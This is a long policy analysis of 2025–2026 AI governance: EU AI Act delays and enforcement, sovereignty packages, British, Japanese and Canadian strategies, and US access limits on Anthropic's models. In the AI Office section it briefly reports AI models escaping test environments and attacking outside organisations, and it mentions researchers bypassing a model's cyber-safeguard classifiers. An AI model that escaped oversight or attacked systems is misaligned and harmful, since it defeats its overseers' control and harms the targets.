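| Machine-readable marks on AI-generated content, for systems on sale before August 2026 | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| Ban on AI that makes child sexual abuse material, or realistic sexual images of real people without their consent | None | 2 December 2026 |
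| Telling people that they are dealing with a machine, and labelling deepfakes | 2 August 2026 | No change |
| Duties for developers of general-purpose models, including those with systemic risk | 2 August 2025 | No change |
| The Commission's power to enforce those developers' duties | 2 August 2026 | No change |

*Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a guide from the Slovenian regulator AKOS, also distinguishes the short delay for marking older systems' output from the other transparency duties, which went ahead. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, as under the original Act.

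For many high-risk systems, the delay will last much longer than 16 months. The Act generally exempts systems already on the market when the rules start to apply, unless their design changes significantly. A company can launch a recruitment tool in November 2027 and keep selling the same version for years without meeting the requirements. Under the old timetable, it would have had to launch the tool by the summer of 2026 to qualify for this exemption. Only systems meant for public authorities must eventually comply even if their design stays the same, and they have until August 2030.

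More than 100 civil-society groups opposed the Commission's wider plan to simplify digital law, which included the Omnibus, and called it a historic rollback of digital rights. The delay does mean that job applicants rejected by biased systems will wait longer for the Act's protection. But without standards and trained inspectors, the rules might have produced a lot of paperwork and little protection in 2026. A delay was reasonable, though the generous exemption for systems launched during it is harder to justify.

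The Omnibus also relaxed some duties permanently. Employers now need only take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, whereas before they had to ensure that it was sufficient. The Commission may limit some of the Act's requirements for products whose safety laws already give equal protection.

### The AI Office starts asking questions

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce model developers' duties through its AI Office. It can demand documents and information. If what developers provide is inadequate, or if it suspects a systemic risk, it can evaluate a model through the developer's interface or source code. European officials had spent that spring asking Anthropic for access to its Mythos model, before the Commission had these powers.

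The Commission can then require a company to reduce the risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Fines can reach 3 percent of worldwide turnover (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). A company can also be fined for giving false information or refusing access.

The Omnibus delayed some rules but also gave the AI Office more to do. The Office alone now oversees most AI products that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, such as ChatGPT, and AI inside the largest online platforms and search engines. If these companies don't comply with certain orders, the Office can charge them up to 5 percent of average daily turnover for each day of delay. The unit that evaluates models had only 36 staff when enforcement began (Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). The Omnibus requires the Commission to provide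 enough staff and expertise but doesn't specify how many people.

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Anthropic then said that Claude had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose company represents model developers in the EU. Other reports date the requests to 1 September, when the Commission spoke about them publicly. More than 30 developers received questions, mostly about safety and copyright, and those with systemic-risk models had to answer additional ones. The AI Office also opened channels for complaints, for whistleblowers and for companies that build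 on others' models.

The Commission took a sharper tone in September, when its spokesman Thomas Regnier told AI developers to get their house in order and said that in extreme cases it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reported that Brussels had not previously raised a recall in connection with particular incidents.

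In October the AI Office sent separate requests to OpenAI and Anthropic after finding the documents they had volunteered insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), a summary of a Euronews report. The office asked how many incidents there had been, whether they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed afterwards. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor, according to Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026).

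As of 6 December, the Commission had only requested information from OpenAI and Anthropic. Bloomberg had reported two days earlier that officials were preparing formal investigations of both companies, which might open in December or January (Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). The EU had not announced a fine or a recall.

Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) questioned in October whether the Act covers these incidents, which a formal case would have to settle. The Act exempts research and testing done before a model goes on the market, and both companies' models broke out during tests. But the Act also requires developers of systemic-risk models to assess dangers that may come from a model's development as well as from its sale and use. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg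 that the incidents might count as a failure of risk assessment. According to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, OpenAI had notified the EU of the Hugging Face breach under the Act, which makes it somewhat awkward for the company to argue that the Act doesn't apply.

If the exemption prevails, the EU could act against a dangerous model that a company sells but not against a more dangerous one that it keeps in its laboratory. That would be a serious gap, because developers' most capable models are often not yet released.

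The AI Office also depends heavily on what companies tell it. In November, several research and campaign groups, two members of the European Parliament and the computer scientist Stuart Russell urged EU leaders to build the capacity to check developers' claims about computing power and test results. They wanted the Commission to be ready to go beyond questioning companies and to evaluate models, impose fines and remove models from the market. With a few dozen evaluators, the Office could probably examine one or two models closely, but it could hardly repeat the tests of every large developer.

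### The Tech Sovereignty package

On 3 June 2026 the Commission presented a plan to reduce Europe's dependence on foreign technology. The European Commission's *Commission proposes tech sovereignty package to strengthen Europe's digital autonomy and resilience* (2026) lists two proposed laws, one on chips and one on cloud computing and AI, along with a strategy for open-source software and a roadmap for AI in the energy system. Parliament and the member governments still have to agree on both laws before either can take effect.

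The chips proposal would support the design and manufacture of advanced chips and limit the wait for permits to 12 months, according to Jones Day's *EU Proposes Tech Sovereignty Package with Major Implications for Digital Markets* (2026). Faster permits would help, but Europe's first Chips Act, of 2023, gives reason for caution about targets. It aimed for a fifth of world chip production by 2030, which the EU's auditors later judged very unlikely. Intel accepted an offer of about €10 billion in German subsidies for a plant in Magdeburg, then abandoned the plant in 2025.

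The proposed Cloud and AI Development Act is intended to triple Europe's data-centre capacity within five to seven years (Chandler, 2026, *EU Unveils Tech Sovereignty Package and Chips Act 2.0*). This is a sensible place to intervene, given the long waits for permits and grid connections. The Act would also add sovereignty requirements to public purchases of cloud services. The Commission began testing this approach in October 2025 by scoring suppliers for its own €180 million contract on criteria such as who owns them and which country's courts can give them orders.

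Under such rules, a hospital might choose a French cloud company over Microsoft even if the French service costs more, because an American order could not directly cut off that service. European cloud companies and the French government have long wanted this kind of preference. They argue that public contracts gave American suppliers much of their early business and that European suppliers need the same chance to grow. American suppliers and their trade associations call the preference discrimination and warn that public bodies would pay more for weaker services. Some of the EU's more trade-minded governments also worry about cost and fear American retaliation.

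Both sides have a case, and the answer probably depends on the service. A public authority can move its stored files to a European company without losing much. But it has few European frontier models to choose from, and a rule against American ones might leave its staff with worse tools.

Open-source software is the cheapest and least controversial part. Nobody can withdraw a program that users are free to copy, though someone still has to pay engineers to maintain it. Open Future's *European Technological Sovereignty Package* (2026) lists the main sums as €2 billion over seven years for open source, €100 billion for cloud, AI and gigafactories, €120 billion for chips and €200 billion for data centres by 2036. The Commission has no budget of that size and hopes to raise most of the money, largely from private investors.

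### France, Germany and Italy

France wants a European company that can compete with the Americans, and Mistral is its best hope. In September 2025 the Dutch company ASML invested €1.3 billion in Mistral and became its largest shareholder, in a deal that valued Mistral at €11.7 billion. The investment reduced the risk that an American company would buy Mistral. In July 2025 Mistral had joined dozens of other large companies in asking for a two-year pause in the AI Act, including the rules for general-purpose models, but it signed the code of practice the same month.

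Germany has less at stake in large language models and much more in manufacturing. The heads of Siemens and SAP called for changes to the AI Act in 2025, and Chancellor Friedrich Merz has argued for exempting industrial AI from much of it. In November 2025, the day before the Commission published the Omnibus, Merz and Macron jointly asked for a 12-month delay to the high-risk rules. The final law delayed them by 16 months for high-risk uses and 12 months for products.

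German manufacturers also got a special arrangement for machinery. The maker of a robot arm that uses AI to stop before it hits a worker would have had to satisfy both the AI Act and the EU's machinery law. The Omnibus removes most of the AI Act's requirements for such machines and requires the Commission to add equivalent rules to the machinery law by August 2028. If the Commission does this well, manufacturers will have one set of procedures and workers will be just as safe. But other industries will probably ask for the same treatment, and each exception makes the Act less of a common standard.

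Germany also accepts American suppliers more readily than France does, as long as the service runs in Germany. Deutsche Telekom and Nvidia built a €1 billion AI cloud for industry in Munich. SAP and OpenAI agreed to offer OpenAI's models to the German public sector through an SAP subsidiary that uses Microsoft's technology. Like other "sovereign" products, the SAP service would still depend on the US government allowing OpenAI to supply foreign customers.

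Italy has a smaller AI industry and has concentrated on social harms. In September 2025 it became the first EU country to pass a broad national AI law. Under the law, anyone who spreads a harmful deepfake can go to prison for one to five years, and children under 14 need a parent's consent to use AI. Doctors and judges may use AI to assist them but must make the decisions themselves. The law also lets the state invest up to €1 billion in companies working on AI, cybersecurity and related technologies. Because the EU's AI Act already governs model developers, Italy did not change their duties and instead used its power over criminal law and the professions.

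These differences affect what the EU can ask of Washington. France gains most from rules that favour European suppliers, while Germany sells far more goods to the United States and has more to lose from tariffs. They agreed easily to delay the rules for high-risk AI because the delay harmed neither country, but they would find it harder to agree on a strong "buy European" rule.

### Are American courts doing the same job?

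Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, told Axios at a G20 meeting in North Carolina in September 2026 that the differences between Europe and America "are not so big when we look at it in practice." She said Europe regulates in advance, while American protections often come from court cases, and the states have hundreds of rules of their own. Washington argued the opposite at the same meeting, where Michael Kratsios launched the Carolina Principles, which urge governments not to create new AI rules or regulators. He said policymakers should not treat every new technology as an entirely new problem (Stan (2026), in *EU tech chief says AI guardrails are coming to the US anyway*).

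Virkkunen could point to Meta's settlement in August of a lawsuit by most of the American states over harm to children. Meta agreed to block teenagers from Facebook and Instagram at night and limit them to two hours a day. It will pay about $12 billion if it acts alone and $17 billion if its competitors adopt similar limits, which gives the states a reason to pursue YouTube and TikTok as well. Echikson (2026), in *US Courts Emerge as Tech's Sheriff*, points out that the settlement goes well beyond anything Europe had imposed. American judges have also ruled against Apple and Google in competition cases, even as Trump's trade office complained that European fines on such companies caused "massive uncertainty".

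These cases show that American courts can be tough on technology companies, but they concern social media, app stores and advertising, and offer little evidence about frontier models. A court usually can't act until someone has been harmed, and the states' case against Meta took three years. Relying on lawsuits may be tolerable for an addictive app, where a judge can order changes and compensation, but it would be a poor way to deal with a model that could help someone make a biological weapon.

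State legislation is better evidence for Virkkunen's view, since California's SB 53 and the European code contain much the same provisions for the largest frontier developers. A company that operates in both places can do much of the compliance work once. The two systems differ more in enforcement. California can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for a violation, while the Commission can examine the model, take it off the European market and fine a company such as Google billions of euros.

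Kratsios could accept much of Virkkunen's description but draw the opposite conclusion, that a new regulator is unnecessary if courts and existing laws already protect people. This argument is reasonable for ordinary uses of AI, such as lending and recruitment, where laws against fraud and discrimination already apply. It is weaker for frontier models, because few older laws require developers to look for dangerous abilities before release. The administration was also trying to override many of the state laws on which Virkkunen's argument depends.

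## 2025 and 2026: Britain, Japan and Canada choose their own courses

Britain, Japan and Canada depend on American AI as much as the EU does, but unlike the EU, they have not placed enforceable duties on developers of frontier models. Britain and Japan mostly tried to benefit from close ties with Washington. Canada put public money into a Canadian supplier and looked for allies to do the same.

### Britain's missing AI bill

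Britain leaves AI to its existing regulators. Since 2023 the government has asked them to apply five principles: safety, transparency, fairness, accountability and a way for people to challenge decisions. The medicines regulator deals with software that reads X-rays, the financial regulator with banks that use AI to judge loans, and the Information Commissioner with recruitment tools that mishandle personal data. These bodies know their industries and can act without waiting for a new law. But all three uses of AI may rely on the same American model, and none of these regulators supervises the company that trained it.

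The Labour government promised to fill this gap. In July 2024 it announced requirements for developers of the most powerful models in the King's Speech, the annual list of planned laws, according to Deniston, Edwards and Bond in *Labour’s plans for AI regulation in the King’s speech*. Ministers first intended a narrow bill that would have made companies submit their models to Britain's safety institute for testing. Tech Monitor reported that in 2025 they put it off for at least a year in favour of a broader bill that would also cover copyright.

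Copyright was the most bitter AI dispute in British politics. The government had proposed letting developers train on published work unless its owner objected, which infuriated musicians, authors and many members of the House of Lords. Safety testing for a few frontier models was much less controversial, but combining it with copyright made the safety rules harder to pass. Ministers also reportedly worried about driving AI companies away and falling out with the new Trump administration.

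The King's Speech of May 2026 contained no AI bill (IAPP, 2026). DLA Piper (2026) found AI measures in other bills instead. One would let companies in any industry try out new products in "sandboxes", controlled settings supervised by regulators. Another would set rules for police use of facial recognition. Neither would require OpenAI or Google to test a model before releasing it in Britain.

The government was more decisive about computing. In January 2025 it accepted a plan by the technology investor Matt Clifford to expand public AI computing capacity at least twentyfold by 2030. Isambard-AI, a supercomputer in Bristol with 5,448 Nvidia chips, opened that summer. The government also promised up to £750 million for a supercomputer in Edinburgh, created zones where data centres get faster planning decisions and help with grid connections, and set aside up to £500 million to support British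 AI companies.

American companies are spending far more. Microsoft accounted for £22 billion of the £31 billion in technology investment announced during Trump's visit in September 2025. Its plans included a machine near London with more than 23,000 Nvidia chips, about four times as many as Isambard has. British businesses will be able to rent computing power in Britain, but Microsoft will remain subject to orders from the American government.

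Foreign companies also own major parts of Britain's AI industry. Google owns DeepMind, and Japan's SoftBank owns most of Arm, the Cambridge chip designer, and all of Graphcore, which once hoped to compete with Nvidia. Britain still has independent companies such as Synthesia and the self-driving developer Wayve, but none trains frontier general-purpose models. The government has instead signed voluntary cooperation agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which give ministers regular contact with the companies but no power to compel them.

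### Japan's law without fines

Japan's parliament passed the AI Promotion Act in May 2025. Most of the law supports research and encourages people to use AI. It also set up a headquarters, led by the prime minister and including every cabinet minister, to write a national plan. Prabhakar and colleagues describe the law as a system of guidance, information requests and public disclosure.

If a Japanese company's image generator produces sexual pictures of real people, officials can investigate, ask the company what happened, advise it on how to stop the abuse and publish what they learn. The Act obliges the company to cooperate but sets no fine for refusing. Japan's laws on privacy, defamation and obscenity still apply, and some of them carry criminal penalties.

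This approach relies on companies caring what the government thinks of them. A large Japanese company usually does, because it deals with the same ministries on many other matters. An American developer with few assets or public contracts in Japan has less to lose. If such a developer also ignores the US government's advice, the Act gives Japan few ways to respond.

Low use of AI gave Japan a practical reason to prefer encouragement. In a government survey for the 2024 financial year, only about 27 percent of people had ever used generative AI, compared with 69 percent in the United States. The first plan under the Act, which the cabinet approved in December 2025, aims to make Japan the easiest country in the world in which to develop and use AI, and eventually to have 80 percent of the public using it.

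Japan's government also supports domestic developers. Its ABCI 3.0 machine, open to users since January 2025, has 6,128 Nvidia H200 chips and a peak speed of 6.22 × 10¹⁸ operations a second. At 40 percent utilisation, the whole machine would take about seven weeks to train a model at the European threshold of 10²⁵ operations, and well over a year to train one at California's threshold of 10²⁶. A public machine cannot be reserved for one customer for a year, so Japanese developers need other computers to approach the frontier.

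Most Japanese developers have chosen smaller models. NTT and Preferred Networks build models that work well in Japanese and can run on a customer's own equipment. Sakana AI, founded in Tokyo by former Google researchers, became known for combining existing models into better ones, which takes much less computing power than training from scratch. In late 2025 the Japanese press reported that the government planned to spend about ¥1 trillion (about $6.5 billion) over five years on a much larger domestic model, partly for use in robots and factories. That is a large sum for Japan, where AI companies raised $1.1 billion from private investors in 2025.

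Japanese industry is nevertheless closely tied to the United States. SoftBank is one of OpenAI's largest investors and has a joint venture with it to sell AI to Japanese companies. Rapidus, a chip manufacturer that the Japanese government has backed with more than ¥1.7 trillion, uses technology from IBM. In its 2025 trade agreement with the United States, Japan also promised to invest $550 billion there, with AI among the eligible industries.

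Japan's chip materials give it more influence than Britain has, but it could hardly withhold them over a dispute about access to a chatbot, because that would hurt Japanese exporters and also stop factories in Taiwan and South Korea.

### Canada buys a stake in Cohere

Canada's government first tried regulation, introducing the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act in June 2022 as part of a larger privacy bill. Companies responsible for "high-impact" systems would have had to assess and reduce the risks, and the worst offences could have cost them C$25 million or 5 percent of worldwide revenue, whichever was higher.

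But the bill left the definition of a high-impact system to later regulations, so companies were unsure whether it applied to them and civil-rights groups whom it would protect. Critics also disliked that the ministry that promoted the industry would police it. The government offered extensive amendments in late 2023, and a parliamentary committee was still working through the bill when Prime Minister Justin Trudeau suspended Parliament in January 2025, which ended all unfinished government bills.

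Mark Carney, who succeeded Trudeau, appointed Canada's first AI minister, Evan Solomon, after the April 2025 election. A 30-day public consultation that autumn drew more than 11,000 submissions, according to Baker McKenzie. Carney published the resulting strategy, AI for All, on 4 June 2026. He promised new laws on privacy and online safety, including rules for chatbots, but no replacement for the failed Act. Companies will be able to seek a voluntary "Trusted AI" certificate for their products.

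CFA's *Ottawa’s AI strategy includes more than $2.3-billion for training, adoption and startups* (2026) puts Canada's new AI spending at more than C$2.3 billion. The Government of Canada's *Canada’s National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2026) lists the main items.

| Purpose | Amount |
|---|---|
| Affordable computing for small and medium-sized businesses | C$700 million |
| Help for businesses to adopt AI, through regional agencies | C$500 million |
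| Growth fund that can take stakes in Canadian AI companies | C$500 million |
| Health projects and health data | C$400 million |
| Turning research into companies | C$130 million |
| Canadian AI Safety Institute | C$50 million |

About 2 percent of the new money goes to the safety institute. The government is more worried that Canadians are not using the technology their universities helped to invent. It wants 60 percent of businesses to use AI by 2034, up from about 12 percent. In an international survey, Canada ranked 42nd of 47 countries on trust in AI and 44th on training. The government argues that stronger protections would make people more willing to use AI. That is a sensible argument for privacy law, though training more workers would probably raise adoption sooner.

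The Canadian government acknowledges that the country depends on foreign technology. Canadian researchers train models on foreign clouds, companies store sensitive data abroad, and almost all advanced chips come from overseas. The government plans to build the most important capabilities at home where it can, share others with trusted allies and buy the rest. It cites an estimate that Canada's commercial users will need 5.5 gigawatts of AI computing by 2030. The domestic projects under negotiation would provide 850 megawatts by then, or 15 percent of that. Foreign cloud companies, most of them American, would supply much of the remainder, and Canada says it will still welcome them.

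Carney warned at the launch that "AI could be weaponised against us" if Canada kept relying on technology it did not own, as Global Government Forum's *Canada publishes new national AI strategy with focus on trust and sovereignty* reported. About a week later, the US government barred foreigners from using Anthropic's two best models. Carney told reporters that the episode showed a need to "build out and diversify", according to Chan.

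Cohere is the centre of that effort. The Toronto company sells language models to businesses and governments, often to run on their own secure systems. Deutscher (2026), in *Cohere and Aleph Alpha agree to merge in reported $20B deal*, gives its 2025 revenue as $240 million, about a hundredth of the annual rate that OpenAI reached early in 2026. Dina (2026), in *‘Frontier fatalism’*, reports that Cohere's recurring revenue rose more than 165 percent in the year to September and that the company had 300 customers.

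In April 2026 Cohere agreed to buy Aleph Alpha, once Germany's main hope of competing with OpenAI. Aleph Alpha had already stopped developing large language models to concentrate on specialised applications (Mukherjee and Pasquini, 2026). Cohere therefore stands to gain mainly German customers, engineers and political support, rather than a second frontier laboratory. The companies signed final terms in September. The combined company would have more than 1,000 employees and headquarters in Toronto and Berlin (Soltys, 2026). Regulators still had to approve the deal, which the companies expected to complete before the end of the year.

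Both governments are backing it with money. Germany plans to be an early major customer and to favour sovereign AI in public purchasing, according to The Decoder. On 29 October, Carney said Canada would invest up to C$1.6 billion in Cohere, about two-thirds of the new spending in the June strategy. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Canada announces landmark investment in Cohere to scale secure, sovereign AI* (2026) lists what Cohere promised in return: at least 1,000 new technical jobs and C$1.7 billion of computing infrastructure in Canada by 2030, a permanent Canadian headquarters and continued work with the country's safety institute. Canada will pay in stages and check progress along the way.

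The investment is part of a funding round of up to C$7 billion, which would value Cohere at C$35.7 billion. Canada's stake would be about 4.5 percent, which would not normally let the government block a sale to an American company, so the promise to keep Cohere's headquarters in Canada matters more than the shares. The other investors include Nvidia and Germany's Schwarz Group, which owns the Lidl supermarkets.

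### Pooling computers, contracts and research

Carney's government wants middle powers to work together on AI projects that none of them can afford alone. It is pursuing this through the Sovereign Technology Alliance, which Canada and Germany launched in Munich on 14 February 2026. The Government of Canada's *Canada and Germany sign AI joint declaration and launch Sovereign Technology Alliance* (2026) covers computing, research and training for skilled workers, but gives no budget and names no other members. The two countries also said they might work with LawZero, Yoshua Bengio's nonprofit in Montreal, on AI systems designed to be safe from the start.

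The June strategy is more ambitious. Under it, members would share data centres, so a German researcher could use a Canadian supercomputer. They would open government contracts to one another's companies, which would give a supplier like Cohere more customers than any one country could. They would also use common AI models, pay for joint research and agree on how to test models for quality and safety.

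Shared standards would be especially useful in an emergency. If the US government cut a German ministry off from an American model, the ministry could switch to a model running on servers in Germany that the alliance had already tested. The replacement might be worse, but the ministry could keep working. Without common standards, its engineers might spend months rebuilding their software to work with a new supplier.

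By June, Canada had signed agreements or joint statements with twelve governments in little more than a year, according to the Prime Minister of Canada (2026). These governments included the EU, Germany and Britain, but not the United States or Japan. Most of the agreements cover trade, investment and research, and do not require anyone to share computing capacity. Fortune (2026) described the Cohere deal as part of a wider search for alternatives to American and Chinese AI that also included South Korea, Israel and the United Arab Emirates.

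The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels, has estimated that a European "CERN for AI", a public research laboratory modelled on the physics centre near Geneva, would cost €30–35 billion in its first three years. A group of rich countries could afford a joint project on that scale. The sum is close to the planned cost of the EU's gigafactories, though far more than anything Canada has budgeted for AI.

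Cohere's plans suggest that a smaller effort could still produce a model that passes California's threshold of 10²⁶ operations. At the roughly €60,000 per chip implied by the gigafactory plans, Cohere's C$1.7 billion for computing would buy fewer than 20,000 chips. If each were two or three times as powerful as an H100, they could train such a model in about two months. But American companies will have moved further ahead by the time Cohere has the chips.

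### Objections to the middle-power plan

Scale is the obvious problem, because the EU, Britain and Japan together host about 8 percent of the world's AI computing capacity, compared with 72 percent in the United States. Much of that 8 percent can't be pooled because it belongs to American cloud companies or already has paying users.

Supporters can reply that the alliance doesn't need to build the best model. A government wants to keep its tax office and hospitals running if an American supplier disappears, and a model somewhat behind the frontier can do most of that work. This is a good argument for pooling as insurance, but it does little to support politicians' and companies' claims about rivalling OpenAI.

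The alliance would also buy most of its chips from Nvidia. Washington could refuse to license new ones, just as it could order a company to withdraw a model. But an export ban would not stop chips already running in Toronto or Berlin. Members would have a few years before their machines became badly outdated, whereas a cloud customer can lose access overnight. That delay seems worth having, even if it falls well short of sovereignty.

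The members' interests may be harder to reconcile than their technology. Canada wants Cohere's jobs and data centres in Canada, and Germany wants a headquarters in Berlin and research in Heidelberg. France has Mistral, which raised €3 billion in September at a valuation of €21 billion and competes with Cohere for many customers. Aidan Gomez, Cohere's chief executive, wants partnerships with every G7 country, but a French minister would find it hard to justify giving public contracts to a Canadian company instead of Mistral. If each government insists on backing its own company, the pool will mostly pay for duplicate work.

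A German ministry that chose Cohere would also depend partly on the Canadian government. Canada is less likely than the United States to cut off an ally, but it sells most of its exports to the United States, so it might come under pressure to cooperate with an American restriction. A stronger alliance would need a binding promise that no member will withdraw service from another, along with copies of the models in each country, but Canada and Germany have announced neither.

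The merger may disappoint. Patience (2026), in *Cohere Acquires Aleph Alpha*, found the reasoning behind it plausible but warned that success would require more than political goodwill. The new company has to combine workforces on two continents while competing with far richer suppliers. Public contracts can give it steady income, but it may then focus on pleasing ministries instead of improving its products.

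Some critics would prefer that the allies bargain for reliable access to American models. In return, the allies could offer assets such as Dutch chip-making machines, Japanese materials, electricity, sites for data centres and millions of customers. At the Évian summit, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind reportedly favoured easier access for democratic allies (Policy Center for the New South, *Évian 2026*, 2026).

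Bargaining would be much cheaper than building, and it would provide better models. But Amodei could not have kept such a promise in June, when the US government ordered the restriction. The guarantee would have to come from that government, which suspended its technology agreement with Britain within three months of signing it. A country can also do both, and it will bargain better if it has another supplier, even a mediocre one.

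### Build, pool or align with the United States

Few governments rely on only one of these approaches. France relies most on building its own industry, while Japan builds some of its own AI but remains closely aligned with the United States. Canada and Germany talk most about pooling resources, although both still buy much American AI. Britain is the clearest example of alignment with the United States.

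| | Cost to the government | Models in normal times | If Washington cuts off access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build | High | Weaker, unless users also buy American ones | Domestic models keep running, but new chips may not arrive |
| Pool | Shared, with difficult negotiations | Weaker, but with more customers and money behind them | Members can switch to allied models if they have prepared |
| Align | Low | The best available | Users lose the service and look for a substitute |

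Alignment with the United States has worked well for Britain and Japan most of the time, and it would make little sense for them to refuse the best tools because they might later lose access. But alignment has given neither country much protection. The June order against Anthropic's models made no exception for close allies. Alignment also gives governments a reason to hesitate before regulating American developers, which may help explain why Britain's AI bill keeps being delayed.

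Pooling is the most attractive answer in theory, but it is also the least tested. At the end of October 2026, the Sovereign Technology Alliance still consisted mainly of declarations and a company that both founders support. A modest version could be useful quite soon, though, because common tests, compatible software and local copies of a few decent models would cost far less than another gigafactory.

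Such models would be good enough to draft letters or answer questions about taxes. They would be less help in cyber defence, where a bank has to find security flaws in its software before an attacker with a stronger model does. The allies still needed American frontier models for that work, and in 2026 they had to ask the American government and companies for access.

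## April to September 2026: limits on access to American models and the Évian summit

In early April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at finding and exploiting security flaws in software that the company did not put it on general sale. It gave about 50 organisations access so that they could repair important software before attackers had an equally strong tool. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* lists the programme's launch partners, which include Amazon's cloud business, Apple, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and the bank JPMorganChase, but no European organisations.

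By the start of June the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). When Microsoft or Apple fixes a flaw, European customers get the fix too. But a French bank also runs software it wrote itself or bought from a small European supplier, and Anthropic's American partners had little reason to check that software.

### ENISA seeks access to Mythos

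The EU wanted ENISA, its cybersecurity agency, to have access to Mythos. The Next Web reported that euro-area finance ministers, the European Central Bank and several member states demanded access after learning that Mythos had found flaws in systems European banks rely on. Anthropic had already let Britain's AI Security Institute test the model. In May, 30 members of the European Parliament wrote to Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, asking that ENISA be given access. A parliamentary committee invited Anthropic to a hearing, but the company declined, citing short notice.

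OpenAI was quicker to help, giving the Commission access to a new model that spring, IAPP reported. Thomas Regnier, the Commission's spokesman, said that once the AI Office had its enforcement powers in August, the Commission would make sure it got access to Mythos if it needed to.

Anthropic offered ENISA access to Mythos after a meeting with the Commission in San Francisco on 29 May. Digital Watch's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to advanced AI security model* reported that the agency could not use the model yet, because the EU first had to set up a secure way to do so. Heise online's *Anthropic opens Mythos* reported that the two sides also had to agree on how much Anthropic could see of EU systems when European bodies used the model. This was reasonable to negotiate, because an agency that uses a company's model to search its own network for weaknesses may be showing the company where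 they are.

On 2 June Anthropic said it would add about 150 organisations from more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing. Many worked in power, water, health care or communications, and each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before it could use Mythos Preview. Anthropic said it planned to include more countries later.

### The order of 2 June

President Trump signed his order on advanced models the same day. Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) gives the full text. Federal agencies had 60 days to design a voluntary system with these steps:

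1. A developer asks the government whether a model in development counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency decides, using a classified test of the model's ability to carry out cyberattacks.
2. If the model is covered, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.
3. The developer and the government together choose the trusted partners who get the model early.

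The 30 days therefore come before the early release to partners, and the public may have to wait longer. An earlier draft allowed 90 days, and some in the industry wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

Trump ruled out using this part of the order to create a compulsory licence for new models. He did not mention allies. The stated purpose of early access was to promote secure innovation and protect critical infrastructure, so a German power company might qualify, but the order gave neither the company nor the German government a way to apply. Anthropic had chosen the foreign partners for Mythos Preview after working with the government. Under the order, developers would in practice choose such partners jointly with Washington.

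### The letter of 12 June

Anthropic released two new models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, on 9 June, before the agencies had designed the system. Both use the same underlying model but have different safeguards. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of Glasswing partners for defensive work. Fable 5 was for the general public, and Anthropic added separate AI systems, called classifiers, to block requests that appeared to seek help with a cyberattack.

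On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick that barred foreign nationals from using either model. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the ban applied inside and outside the United States and covered the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality at short notice, so it switched off both models for everyone but kept its older models available.

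The government acted because researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, had found a way round some of Fable 5's safeguards. The government and Anthropic disagreed about how serious this was. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) quotes David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, who said the method made a cyber weapon usable. In Sacks's account, officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and imposed the ban only after the company refused. He accused Anthropic of having "prioritized the continued offering of the consumer model over safety".

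Anthropic said the method was narrow and had revealed only minor flaws. It later tested several of its older models and some from competitors, and found that less capable models could produce the same results. If that is right, attackers could still get those results after Fable 5 was withdrawn. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) adds that the Commerce Department's testing centre agreed that the model's safeguards were extremely strong. Anthropic wanted its product back on sale, and the government never published evidence that would let others check the company's account. But anyone with access to the Amazon report could repeat Anthropic's comparison, which makes it more useful than the general warnings on the other side.

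Anthropic's relations with the administration were already bad. Earlier in the year the Pentagon had labelled the company a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic was fighting the decision in court. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth welcomed the ban on Fable and Mythos as proof he had been right. This made the order look like a punishment to some observers, although two weeks later the government also put limits on OpenAI, with which it had no similar dispute.

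Anthropic complained that Lutnick's order had neither an outside expert assessment of the risk nor legal protection for companies against arbitrary decisions. The company did not object to a government having the power to block a model, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had proposed such a power, with both safeguards, in an essay that month.

### Was using the model an export?

The Commerce Department controls exports under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Normally it publishes a list of controlled goods, software and technology, which companies check to see whether they need a licence. To act faster, it can send a single company an "is informed" letter, a private notice that a particular export now requires a licence. According to Just Security, Commerce has used such letters fairly regularly to control sales of chips and chip-making equipment to China.

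Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies the two provisions that Lutnick invoked. One, a section of the 2018 act, allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other, a regulation, lets the department require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. Lutnick cited that risk in his letter, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

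The ban covered some people in the United States because of a rule on "deemed exports". If a company in San Francisco gives controlled technology to a Canadian engineer in its office, the law treats this as an export to Canada. American citizens and permanent residents can receive the technology freely.

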